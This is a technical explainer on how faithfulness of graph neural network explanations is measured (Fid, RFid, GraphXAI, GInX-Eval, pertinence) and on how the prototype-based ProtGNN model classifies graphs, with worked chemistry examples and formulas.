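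The entropy penalty described earlier makes intermediate mask weights less common but doesn't rule them out. Faithfulness therefore has to be measured on the subgraph that people will see, because a good score for the fractional mask is weak evidence that that subgraph is faithful.

### Fragments the network has never met

A fragment cut from a molecule is usually not a valid molecule itself. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) shows how this affects a GIN trained on MUTAG, using fragments that are valid explanations of why a molecule is toxic. After the readout, the fragments' embeddings lay nearer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones, and the network classified the fragments as non-toxic. Projecting embeddings into two dimensions distorts distances, but two different projection methods gave the same impression.

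The Fid scores then reflect both whether the fragment matters and how the network treats unusual inputs. Removing the chlorine from the example molecule leaves nitrobenzene, and removing the nitro group leaves chlorobenzene. Both are ordinary compounds, so the network's outputs on them are fairly informative. A lone chlorine atom or a detached nitro group is far from the training data, so the invented values of 0.80 and 0.30 for those fragments could come mostly from how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Fid⁺ is therefore more reliable than Fid⁻ for this molecule. If the explanation were in the middle of a ring system, both the fragment and the rest of the molecule would be unusual inputs.

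Amara and colleagues also ranked explainers by faithfulness, which measures how close the model's prediction on the explanation is to its original prediction. For comparison, they included three artificial explainers: one returned the known correct explanation, one returned its exact opposite, and one scored edges at random. The correct explanation had a faithfulness of only about 0.5 out of 1 on every data set where it was known, except Benzene. Random scores ranked highest on BA-2Motifs, and the opposite of the correct explanation ranked highest by a wide margin on MNISTbin, which is made from images of handwritten digits.

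The ranking of explainers also depended on how edges were removed. Amara and colleagues either deleted the edges and any nodes left without edges, or kept every node and set the edge weights to zero. The top three explainers differed between the two procedures on every dataset except Benzene.

These results cast doubt on the faithfulness score, the answer key or both. An explanation that matches the answer key could score badly because the network predicts unreliably on a fragment of a graph, or because the network never used the pattern in the answer key. Amara and colleagues say that the faithfulness score cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

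### Planted shapes as an answer key

Comparing explanations with a shape planted in the graph avoids running the network on fragments of the graph, but it only works if the network uses the shape. The shape may also be so easy to find that a randomly chosen node or edge can recover it. Agarwal and colleagues take this point from an earlier paper, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*.

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a clear case of a network that ignored the planted shape. They trained three types of network on four synthetic data sets, and the best network of each type classified every test graph correctly. In BA-2Motifs, however, a house has one more edge than a ring of five nodes, so nodes have 2.08 neighbours on average in every house graph and exactly 2 in every ring graph. A network can get every label right from this average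 alone, without detecting the house. The same shortcut works in two of the other three data sets. It is even easier to find in Christiansen and colleagues' version of BA-2Motifs, which gives each node its number of edges as a feature.

To see which rule each network had learned, Fontanesi and colleagues compared its explanations with two answer keys. One key contained the nodes of the planted shape. The other contained every node with more than three neighbours, because such nodes raise the average. The score is the chance that an explanation ranks a node from the key above a node outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They used Integrated Gradients and class activation mapping (CAM), which splits the output into one contribution per node. These are their results on BA-2Motifs for a GIN and for a graph echo state network, which applies one layer with fixed, untrained weights over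 and over:

| Network | Explainer | Match with planted shape | Match with well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo state network | Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Echo state network | CAM | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Both explainers are perfect when judged by the rule that the echo state network seems to have learned. Judging them by the planted shape alone makes them look mediocre, even though they reported the network correctly.

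The study relies on explainers to find out what the networks learned, which is a weakness when two explainers disagree. On another data set, with a planted grid, Integrated Gradients matched the well-connected nodes best for the GIN (1.00 against 0.86), while CAM matched the grid best (0.95 against 0.82). Fontanesi and colleagues think node features that carry no information distort the gradient method's results, and they favor CAM. They set GNNExplainer aside as unreliable because most of its scores were closer to those of random explanations than to those of the other two methods.

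### GraphXAI and GInX-Eval

To improve on flawed ground-truth explanations, Agarwal and colleagues built GraphXAI (2022), a benchmark with a generator that makes graphs with known explanations and controls their size, their node features and how alike neighbouring nodes are. They trained three-layer GIN and GCN models and ran eight explainers, with random explanations as a reference: plain gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer. They kept the top 25% of nodes, edges or features from each explainer.

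An explanation's accuracy is the number of items it shares with the answer key, divided by the number that appear in either. A five-node explanation that includes three nodes of a five-node house gets 3/7, or 0.43. Unfaithfulness is the Unf score described earlier. No explainer did well on everything. SubgraphX did best on average on the generated node-classification data, with explanations 146% more accurate and 65% less unfaithful than those of the other methods. On node features, the best method beat random choice by only 0.001 in faithfulness.

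Explainers did much worse when the known explanation was large. For house-shaped explanations, the average Unf across all eight explainers was 0.75. A single explanation with that score could lower a class probability from 0.95 to about 0.19. Unf was 60% lower for triangles. The fixed 25% cutoff may account for some of this gap, because it truncates any explanation that takes up more than a quarter of the graph.

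GraphXAI's Unf score still relies on the network's answers to altered inputs. *GInX-Eval*, a year later, took on that problem by letting the network adapt. For each explainer, Amara and colleagues remove the top-ranked 10% of edges from every training and test graph, train the existing network further on the reduced training graphs, and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. They repeat this at 20%, 30% and so on. If accuracy falls even after the extra training, the removed edges held information that the network could not get elsewhere. With Acc(*t*) as the accuracy after removing a fraction *t* of the edges, the two scores are

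$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{Acc}(t), \qquad \mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\dots,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1)-\mathrm{GInX}(t)\big)$$

EdgeRank gives higher scores to explainers that rank the important edges first. If accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.50 when the first 10% of edges are removed, the score is 1 × 0.40 = 0.40. If the same drop happens only between 80% and 90% removal, the score is 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08.

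The experiments tested a dozen explainers on GIN and GAT models, using six graph-classification data sets. In most cases the explainers were no better than random edge scores. GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer and most of the methods that train a network to generate explanations did better than the gradient-based ones.

The extra training changes the network, so the test no longer examines the one that made the prediction. In the earlier example of the network that relies on chlorine, an explainer correctly ranks the chlorine bonds first, and the procedure removes them. During the extra training, the network may learn to use nitro groups instead, and its accuracy recovers. The explainer would then get a poor score even though it was right about the original network. Amara and colleagues acknowledge a related effect: when several edges carry the same information, removing the first ones doesn't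 affect accuracy, which falls suddenly once the last one is removed. They also consider the procedure too computationally demanding for routine use, and propose it for checking explainers and answer keys. It measures how much information the edges hold about the label, which is related to faithfulness but not the same.

### Removing less of the graph

Robust fidelity, which comes from the paper that traced the failures of the Fid scores to off-distribution inputs, needs no further training. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) describes RFid⁻ as the average change in the predicted probability over many random deletions of edges outside the explanation. RFid⁺ is the same average for edges inside the explanation.

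For a molecule with 26 bonds and a six-bond explanation, Fid⁻ deletes all 20 bonds outside the explanation. RFid⁻ with a deletion probability of 0.3 deletes about six of them at a time, which leaves something closer to the original molecule. Even so, deleting one bond from a ring can produce a structure absent from the training data. RFid⁻ may also miss a real dependence, because if the network needs only one of several similar groups outside the explanation, random deletion will often leave one of them intact.

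### Eight explainers in 2026

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, gave up answer keys altogether and compared explainers by how quickly their top-ranked items change the prediction. They produced about two million explanations for two-layer GCN and GAT models on five data sets, with predictions about both nodes and edges. Their main score for faithfulness is pertinence. It removes edges in the explainer's order, from the most important down, and compares the output after each removal with the output after the same number of random removals. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further:

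$$\text{Pertinence} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\{C_{\text{expl}}(k) < C_{\text{rand}}(k)\}$$

Here $C(k)$ is the output after *k* removals, and *K* is the number of removals the explainer's order needs to change the prediction, capped at 100. Nerini and colleagues average the score over many random orders. Suppose the explainer's order gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, and a random order gives 0.90, 0.85, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48. Pertinence is then 4/5, because the explainer's probability is lower at every step except the third, and a tie doesn't count. For node features, they replace the values with those from a real example that the model classifies differently, which is less artificial than setting them to zero.

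Their results for node classification were as follows. Compactness is the average number of edges that had to go before the prediction changed.

| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Compactness, edges (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 37.0 |
| Input × gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 38.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 42.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | 0.75 | 43.1 |
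| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 39.6 |
| Plain gradients | 0.61 | 0.68 | 42.1 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 39.6 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 61.4 |

Input × gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are variants that discard some signals on the way back through the network. GraphMask learns which messages the network doesn't need. Compactness varies a lot between data sets, with standard deviations above 20, so only GraphMask stands out on that measure. On edges, GNNExplainer barely beat a random order, and in node regression it did slightly worse than a random order, scoring 0.48.

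A score below 0.5 can mean less than it appears to, because ties count as failures and a graph with many equally relevant edges therefore scores lower. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge this in their main text, yet in their appendix they advise practitioners to reject any explanation that scores below 0.5. Their software is proprietary, so the figures are hard for others to check.

The benchmark also measured how much an explainer's output changes when it runs again on the same input. GNNExplainer scored 0.96 for edges in node classification, on a scale where identical masks score 1 and two masks with no edge in common would score 0.29. This is more stable than one would expect from the film sentence. But the score compares full masks, including their fractional values, so a few edges could still swap places across a cut-off without changing the score much.

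Nerini and colleagues' ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in *GInX-Eval*, which placed GNNExplainer above the gradient methods. Nerini and colleagues think gradient methods do well because these methods have direct access to the network's weights. That cannot be the whole reason, since GNNExplainer also uses gradients through the network to adjust its mask. *GInX-Eval* covers only the classification of whole graphs, which Nerini and colleagues leave out. They also excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP because these could not handle every task, lacked an open-source licence or did not score both features and edges. *GInX-Eval* continues training the network after removing edges, while Nerini and colleagues do not. The two studies alone cannot show which explainers are more faithful, because their scores measure different things.

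### Why the scores are not interchangeable

Azzolin and colleagues put this on a formal footing. They show that the usual scores all follow one template. For sufficiency it is

$$\mathrm{Suf}(E) = \operatorname*{mean}_{G' \sim p_E}\; d\big(p(\cdot \mid G),\; p(\cdot \mid G')\big)$$

where $p_E$ is a rule for generating altered graphs $G'$ that still contain the explanation *E*, and *d* measures how far the output has moved. The template for necessity alters the explanation and keeps the rest. Each score fills in the blanks differently. Unf, in Agarwal and colleagues' version, sets the features outside the explanation to zero and leaves the edges in place. Fid⁻ also deletes the edges. RFid⁻ deletes a random selection of them.

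Ethanol shows how much this can matter. After one layer of the GCN from the first section, the embedding of the oxygen is (0.41, 0.50). If the explanation is the oxygen atom alone, setting the carbons' features to zero changes this embedding to (0, 0.50). Deleting the bond as well leaves the oxygen with no neighbour, so *d* for that atom falls from 2 to 1 and its embedding becomes (0, 1.00). If the network classifies the atom by whether the second number exceeds 0.75, the explanation is perfectly sufficient by the first score but fails by the second, because only deleting the bond changes the predicted class.

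Azzolin and colleagues prove that two scores for the same explanation can disagree as much as the scale allows if they use different altered graphs. Suppose an explanation scores perfectly on one set of altered graphs. If another graph contains the explanation but gets a very different output from the network, a score based only on that graph will rate the explanation as badly as possible. The proof requires that the first set be finite and that such a graph exist, and both conditions are usually met. It does not predict how often common scores disagree.

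In a milder example, they scored the sufficiency of explanations from three networks that select their own subgraphs, GSAT, LECI and CIGA, on a synthetic data set called Motif2. They used two scoring procedures. The first replaced the part of the graph outside the explanation with the same part of another graph or removed random edges, and the second only removed edges. On a scale of 0 to 100, LECI led GSAT by 81 to 78 under the first procedure, and GSAT led LECI by 84 to 82 under the second. Scores varied by up to 3 points between training runs, so these two networks are close to a tie. CIGA's score changed more, rising from 65 under the first procedure to 73 under the second, though only the procedure differed.

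A bank that explains its loan decisions could choose whichever procedure makes its explanations look most faithful, so Azzolin and colleagues say that anyone who certifies explanations should have to disclose the procedure.

The necessity scores Fid⁺ and RFid⁺ do not penalize an explanation for including irrelevant edges. Suppose a one-layer GNN classifies the first node in a chain of ten. Only the first edge can affect the prediction, because one layer passes information only between adjacent nodes. Fid⁺ removes the whole explanation, so an explanation with just the first edge and one with all nine edges get the same score. RFid⁺ also scores them equally, because it removes each edge in the explanation with a fixed probability, and the chance of removing the first edge does not depend on how many others are included.

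Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation, set as a share of the average graph size in the data set. A single deletion removes the important edge from a two-edge explanation half the time, but from a nine-edge explanation only one time in nine, so padding an explanation with unimportant edges lowers its score. They tested this on Motif2 with GSAT's explanations, comparing the top 30% of edges with the top 90%. The larger explanation scored slightly better on RFid⁺, 21 against 18, but worse on the new score, 34 against 54.

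### When only the whole graph is perfectly faithful

The same paper proves a theorem that comes close to Rudin's argument, but for graphs. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph alters the output, strictly necessary if every change to the explanation alters it, and strictly faithful if it has both properties. They prove that, for certain ordinary GNNs, the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph when the prediction is about a graph, and everything within *L* steps of the node when it is about a node, where *L* is the number of layers.

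An explanation that depends only on the graph and the number of layers is useless for understanding the model's reasoning, because it would be the same whatever the network had learned.

The conditions are narrow enough to need spelling out:

- The task has two classes. With two, any change in the output changes both probabilities. With three, the probability of the predicted class could stay put while the others shifted.
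- The GNN is injective, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same output. The proof requires this of the final probabilities as well as of the embeddings.
- The alterations may remove or change parts of the graph but not add new ones. If additions are allowed, a strictly faithful explanation may not exist, because someone could always add a pattern that belongs to the other class.
- The measure of change is a distance between probability distributions or a difference in the probability of the predicted class. Counting only changes of class would break the proof.
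- For predictions about nodes, each layer passes messages only between neighbours.

Under these conditions, an explanation is not strictly sufficient if it leaves out any part of the graph whose information can reach the prediction. Injectivity means that altering the omitted part changes the output, though perhaps only slightly.

GNN designers want injectivity because it lets a network distinguish as many graphs as message passing allows. Azzolin and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between this power and how well anyone can explain the network. But many networks in use are not injective. The plain GCN in the first section gives ethanol and acetaldehyde the same embedding, and a network with ReLU units can map different graphs to the same output whenever the graphs differ only where the units return zero. The theorem also does not cover networks that select a subgraph and then predict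 only from it, which is part of the case for building explanations into the model.

The result applies only to perfectly faithful explanations. Azzolin and colleagues say in a footnote that more informative explanations are available if we accept ones that are "faithful enough" and smaller than the whole graph. That is also the best reply to Rudin, but someone has to decide how faithful is enough. In the chlorine example, the model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.80 from the chlorine atom alone and 0.90 from the whole molecule. The chlorine is therefore a sufficient explanation with a tolerance of 0.15 but not with a tolerance of 0.01. At 0.01, even the molecule without its nitro group is not sufficient, because its probability is 0.88.

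## How does ProtGNN classify a graph by comparing it with learned cases?

Explanations made after training can be wrong because a separate procedure has to infer what the network relied on. Zhang and colleagues designed ProtGNN to avoid that step. The model compares the embedding of an input graph with a small set of prototypes, turns each distance into a similarity score, and adds up the scores for each class. Its explanation shows the same scores, each next to the part of a training graph that the prototype represents.

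Comparing a graph with learned cases is a form of case-based reasoning, which Kolodner defines as using old experiences to understand and solve new problems. Similarly, chemists search for drug candidates by checking new molecules for functional groups, small groups of atoms they know from other compounds.

### Recognising birds by their parts

ProtGNN adapts ProtoPNet, an earlier image classifier. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which was designed to classify images by comparing them with typical examples, roughly as a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours. The main test used photographs of 200 bird species.

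ProtoPNet first runs a photograph through a convolutional network, the standard type of neural network for images, which produces a 7 × 7 grid of embeddings, one for each region of the photograph. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, which are lists of numbers the same length as one region's embedding. For each prototype, the model measures the distance to all 49 embeddings, converts the distances to similarity scores and keeps the highest score. A final layer then computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores for each species.

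Given a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet matched the head to one of that species' prototypes with a score of 6.499 and the wing to another with a score of 4.392. Its explanation shows each part next to the matching part of a training photograph. Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's designers, had complained that heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" could look the same. ProtoPNet's explanations for two species would differ even if both pointed to the head, because each would show a different training example.

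Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes. The last layer stays fixed during this stage, with a weight of 1 between each prototype and its own species and −0.5 between each prototype and every other species. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest region in a training photograph of the same species. The third adjusts only the last layer and pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid explanations like "this is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a sparrow". The prototypes and the convolutional layers don't change after projection, so each prototype in the finished model is exactly the embedding of a real image region.

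### Why graphs are harder

A photograph divided into a 7 × 7 grid has 49 candidate regions, few enough for a computer to check them all. In a graph, the candidates are connected subgraphs, and their number depends heavily on the graph's shape. A chain of 24 nodes has 300 connected subgraphs, while a hub joined to 23 other nodes has more than eight million.

Edges also cause a problem because they are discrete. Gradient descent can change the numbers in a prototype by small amounts, but a bond in a molecule is either present or absent. A learned prototype therefore usually doesn't correspond to any actual graph that could be drawn.

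Zhang and colleagues avoid the first difficulty in the basic version of ProtGNN by pooling the whole input into one graph embedding and comparing that with each prototype. This version searches through subgraphs only during training, to find a real piece of a graph for each prototype. An extended version, ProtGNN+, does compare parts of the input with the prototypes.

### Five prototypes per class

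The backbone of ProtGNN can be a GCN, a GAT or a GIN, with the node embeddings added up or reduced to their maximum to give the graph embedding *h*. Each class has five prototypes of the same length as *h*, so a task with two classes has ten. The similarity between a prototype $p_k$ and the graph is

$$\mathrm{sim}(p_k, h) = \ln\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad d^2 = \lVert p_k - h\rVert_2^2$$

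Here $d^2$ is the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. ProtoPNet uses the same formula. The constant ε, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.0001, keeps the score finite when the two lists are identical.

| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

The last layer multiplies each prototype's similarity score by a weight and adds the results for each class, and the softmax function converts these totals into probabilities. Scores are never negative, so a distant prototype adds almost nothing to its class's total and does not lower it.

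Suppose a model has two classes with two prototypes each, and every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. An input graph has squared distances of 0.01 and 1 from class A's prototypes, and 1 and 4 from class B's.

| Class | Score from first prototype | Score from second prototype | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.61 | 0.69 | 5.30 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The probability of class A is $e^{5.30}/(e^{5.30}+e^{0.92})$, or about 0.99. This prediction depends on one close match. Without that prototype, A's total would fall from 5.30 to 0.69, and the model would predict B with a probability of 0.56. Anyone can redo this sum from the explanation, which is not possible with a highlighted subgraph from GNNExplainer. However, the sum covers only the last steps of the calculation and doesn't show how the backbone computed *h*.

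Zhang and colleagues describe ProtGNN's weights of 1 and 0 as initial values, and their case study shows the prototypes "with the largest weights for each class", so the weights evidently change during training. A full explanation therefore has to include the weights as well as the scores. If the close match above had a weight of 0.1, it would add only 0.46 to A's total.

### What the training rewards

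A model can classify well with prototypes that explain nothing. For this reason, ProtGNN's training objective adds three terms to the usual classification loss, the cross-entropy (CrsEnt), which is low when the correct class gets a high probability:

$$\text{Loss} = \mathrm{CrsEnt} + 0.10\,\mathrm{Clst} + 0.05\,\mathrm{Sep} + 0.01\,\mathrm{Div}$$

$$\mathrm{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p \in P_{y_i}} \lVert h_i - p\rVert_2^2 \qquad \mathrm{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p \notin P_{y_i}} \lVert h_i - p\rVert_2^2$$

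$$\mathrm{Div} = \sum_{k}\;\sum_{\substack{p,\,q \in P_k \\ p \neq q}} \max\big(0,\ \cos(p,q) - 0.3\big)$$

There are *n* training graphs, $h_i$ is the embedding of graph *i*, $y_i$ is its class, and $P_k$ is the set of prototypes for class *k*.

The cluster cost (Clst) is low when each graph is close to at least one prototype of its own class. Without it, a graph could get the right label while resembling none of the prototypes, because cross-entropy depends only on the difference between the class totals. For example, if a graph's squared distance is 4 from each of the five class A prototypes and 100 from each of the five class B prototypes, the model predicts A with a probability of 0.74, but the explanation lists five class A cases that the graph barely resembles. Only one prototype has to be close for the cost to be low, so different prototypes can cover different kinds of graph in the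 same class.

The separation cost (Sep) has a minus sign, so the loss falls as graphs move away from the nearest prototype of another class. Without this cost, a prototype might represent something common to both classes, such as a benzene ring. It would then match harmless molecules as well as mutagenic ones, so a match would be a poor reason for either label. ProtoPNet also discourages shared prototypes with weights of −0.5 between a prototype and the other species. ProtGNN starts these weights at zero, so it relies more on the separation cost.

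In the worked example, cross-entropy is 0.012, the cluster cost adds 0.001, and the separation cost subtracts 0.05. Training would keep pushing the graph and the class B prototypes apart even though the prediction is already nearly certain.

Zhang and colleagues added the diversity loss (Div) because some prototypes ended up very close together in their experiments. If all five prototypes of a class stood for a nitro group, the explanation would contain the same reason five times, and the same evidence would be counted five times in the classification. The diversity loss penalises two prototypes of one class when the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.3 (an angle of less than about 73 degrees).

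The loss depends on angles while the similarity score depends on distances, so the penalty on two prototypes may not reflect how similarly they score graphs. The prototypes (1, 0) and (3, 0) point in the same direction, so they get the maximum penalty even though the squared distance between them is 4. The prototypes (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are at right angles and get no penalty, but they are so close together that most graphs would score almost the same on both.

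Later work on images replaced the distance with an angular similarity. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues write that networks like ProtoPNet are hard to train because they are very sensitive to their settings, and that angular similarity makes the original ProtoPNet much less sensitive. Zhang and colleagues, however, report that ProtGNN is robust to its settings.

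### Turning a prototype into a subgraph

A prototype is a list of numbers, which tells a chemist nothing. ProtGNN makes it visible in the same way as ProtoPNet, by replacing it with the embedding of the nearest real example. Here the examples are subgraphs of training graphs from the prototype's class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{\tilde h \in H_j} \lVert \tilde h - p_j\rVert_2$$

where $H_j$ contains the embeddings of all those subgraphs. The backbone computes each embedding by treating the subgraph as a graph of its own.

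Ethanol is small enough to work through by hand. With the two-layer GCN from the first section, the embedding of the whole molecule was (2.05, 0.92). Suppose training has moved a prototype to (1.2, 0.9), and ethanol is the only training graph in the class. These are the candidates:

| Piece of ethanol | Embedding | Squared distance to the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| one carbon | (1, 0) | 0.85 |
| oxygen | (0, 1) | 1.45 |
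| two carbons | (2, 0) | 1.45 |
| carbon and oxygen | (1, 1) | 0.05 |
| whole molecule | (2.05, 0.92) | 0.72 |

Projection moves the prototype from (1.2, 0.9) to (1, 1), so the explanation can now show it as a carbon bonded to an oxygen. It also lowers ethanol's similarity to the prototype from 0.87 to 0.64, because the whole molecule is further from the new position. If the prototype had been far from every real subgraph, the change could have been large enough to alter predictions. Training with the cluster cost makes this less likely, although that cost measures distances to whole graphs, not subgraphs.

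Larger molecules have too many subgraphs to list, so ProtGNN runs the same Monte Carlo tree search as SubgraphX on the training graphs, again with λ = 5 and 20 routes. It scores each subgraph by its similarity to the prototype instead of its Shapley value. To keep the remaining subgraph connected, ProtGNN removes only peripheral nodes, which have the fewest neighbours. It considers up to ten removals at each step and ends a route when five or fewer nodes are left. ProtGNN then replaces the prototype with the embedding of the highest-scoring subgraph found anywhere in the search.

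Training lasts up to 500 epochs (passes through the training data). The published algorithm projects the prototypes every 50 epochs once the epoch number exceeds 100, so the first projection happens at epoch 150 and there are at most eight. Each requires a separate search for every prototype, and projection accounts for most of the extra training time.

Between projections, gradient descent continues to change both the prototypes and the backbone, so a prototype that exactly matched the embedding of a carbon–oxygen pair at epoch 150 may no longer match it at epoch 170. ProtoPNet avoids this by changing only the last layer after the final projection. ProtGNN projects at epoch 500 if training gets that far, but the experiments used early stopping based on validation accuracy, and the published algorithm does not add a projection when a run ends early. In such a run, the drawn subgraph may only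 approximate the prototype that the model uses.

### ProtGNN+ and the matching part of the input

Basic ProtGNN can identify a prototype that a molecule resembles and display it as, say, a nitro group, but it doesn't show which part of the molecule is responsible for the match. For the benzene ring with a chlorine and a nitro group, the model compares the prototype with an embedding of all ten atoms. The chlorine or the ring may therefore bring that embedding close to the prototype, though a chemist would naturally assume that the nitro group did.

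ProtGNN+ looks for the part of the input that is most similar to each prototype and computes the similarity from that part alone. Tree search could find these parts, but the model would have to repeat it for every graph and every prototype throughout training, which takes hours even on a small data set. Zhang and colleagues instead train a small neural network that gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1:

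$$e_{ij} = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}([z_i;\, z_j;\, p_k])\big)$$

The inputs are the embeddings of the edge's two end nodes and the prototype $p_k$. This is close to PGExplainer's network, except for the added prototype, which allows the same bond to get a high weight for one prototype and a low weight for another. The network has three layers, and its size doesn't depend on the size of the graph. Training adjusts it to maximise

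$$\mathrm{sim}\big(p_k, f(G_s)\big) - 0.01\,\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i,j} e_{ij} - 10\Big)$$

where $f(G_s)$ is the embedding that the backbone gives the weighted subgraph.

The second term is the size budget, which penalizes a total bond weight above ten. A benzene ring with a nitro group has nine bonds between heavy atoms, so the whole structure fits within the budget at full weight. If a molecule's 26 bonds all had a weight of 0.5, the total would be 13 and the penalty 0.03. Once the total has passed ten, another bond at full weight adds 0.01 to the penalty, so it is still selected if it raises the similarity by more than 0.01. Unlike the tree search used for projection, the objective does not keep the selected edges connected.

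ProtGNN+ uses weighted subgraphs to make its prediction, whereas PGExplainer computes edge weights after the GNN has made its prediction, so they have no effect on it. With ten prototypes, ProtGNN+ selects ten subgraphs, runs the backbone on each one and passes the ten similarity scores to the last layer. The prototypes come from every class, so for a mutagenic molecule the model also selects the part most similar to each harmless prototype. The edge weights can still be fractional, so ProtGNN+ has the same cut-off problem as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer.

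The edge network starts training after 200 warm-up epochs, when the backbone and prototypes have stabilised. Each later epoch updates the backbone and prototypes with the main loss, then the edge network with its own objective. Zhang and colleagues kept tree search for projection because the edge network needs its own training and might make optimisation less stable.

Both versions can also classify nodes, with projection and edge selection limited to the neighbourhood that can affect the node's prediction.

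### The mutagenicity example

As an example, Zhang and colleagues applied ProtGNN+ with a GCN backbone to a molecule from MUTAG. Their figure shows several prototypes for each class, the part of the molecule that the model matched with each prototype, and the similarity scores and weights. The prototypes for the mutagenic class include nitro groups and carbon rings, and the model matched the first one with the molecule's nitro group and part of a ring. Adding up the weighted scores gives the prediction, but readers cannot redo the whole sum because the figure leaves out the prototypes with smaller weights.

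The result is plausible because it agrees with what chemists associate with mutations, but it is weaker evidence of how the model separates the two classes. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MUTAG* describes the data set as a collection of nitroaromatic compounds, molecules with a nitro group attached to an aromatic ring such as benzene. If that holds throughout the set, harmless compounds also contain a ring and a nitro group, and a prototype showing the two together would match both classes. The model could still be using something more specific, such as a larger system of joined rings around the nitro group. The study that produced the data related mutagenicity to molecular orbital energies and to hydrophobicity (a compound's tendency to avoid water), which are properties of the whole molecule.

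It would be useful to run the model on the harmless compounds and compare their scores on the same prototypes. If these compounds match the nitro prototype as strongly as the mutagenic ones do, the model must be using other prototypes to tell the two classes apart. The separation cost used in training should discourage prototypes that match both classes equally well, but with a weight of 0.05 it cannot rule them out.

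Zhang and colleagues compare ProtGNN+ with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on one mutagenic molecule and on one node in a synthetic graph with planted house-shaped subgraphs. In their figure, ProtGNN+ highlights the nitro group and the house, while the other two methods miss them or find only parts. Two examples are too few to establish much, and the comparison measures agreement with an expected pattern. In a t-SNE plot, which draws embeddings in two dimensions, prototypes from BBBP lie in the middle of clusters of graphs from that data set, as they should if the cluster cost works.

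Zhang and colleagues write that ProtGNN's explanations are "always faithful" because the model uses them in its computation. Other researchers have since questioned this claim, and *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) uses a masking test to re-examine ProtGNN's explanations of whole classes.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

ProtGNN predicts from the whole graph, while ProtGNN+ uses only parts of it, which could change the prediction. Theorem 1 gives conditions under which a graph that ProtGNN classifies correctly gets the same label from ProtGNN+. The theorem closely follows one that Chen and colleagues proved for ProtoPNet, and the margin is the same in both. Chen and colleagues' theorem covers how projection changes the prototypes, while Zhang and colleagues apply the argument to how selecting a subgraph changes the input's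 embedding.

Let *h* be the embedding of the whole graph, *p* a prototype and *h′* the embedding of the subgraph that ProtGNN+ selects for that prototype. The theorem assumes the following, for some number δ between 0 and 1:

- Both models have the same backbone, and every class has the same number *m* of prototypes.
- The last layer has a weight of exactly 1 between a prototype and its own class, and exactly 0 otherwise.
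- For every prototype of the correct class, $\lVert h-h'\rVert \le (\sqrt{1+\delta}-1)\lVert h-p\rVert$ and $\lVert h-p\rVert \le \sqrt{1-\delta}$.
- For every prototype of another class, $\lVert h-h'\rVert \le \theta\lVert h-p\rVert - \sqrt{\epsilon}$, where θ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1-1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$.

If ProtGNN classifies the graph correctly, and its total for the correct class is ahead of every other class by at least

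$$2m\,\ln\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

then ProtGNN+ also classifies it correctly.

The margin comes from limiting how much one similarity score can change. For a prototype of the correct class, the third condition means that selecting the subgraph can multiply the squared distance by at most 1 + δ, so the denominator of the similarity formula grows by at most that factor. The numerator, $d^2+1$, is at most 2 − δ before the selection and cannot fall below 1. The score can therefore drop by at most ln((1 + δ)(2 − δ)). By a similar argument, the score for a prototype of another class can rise by at most the same amount. With *m* prototypes per class, the correct class's total can fall by *m* times this amount while another class's total rises by *m* times this amount, which explains the factor of 2*m*.

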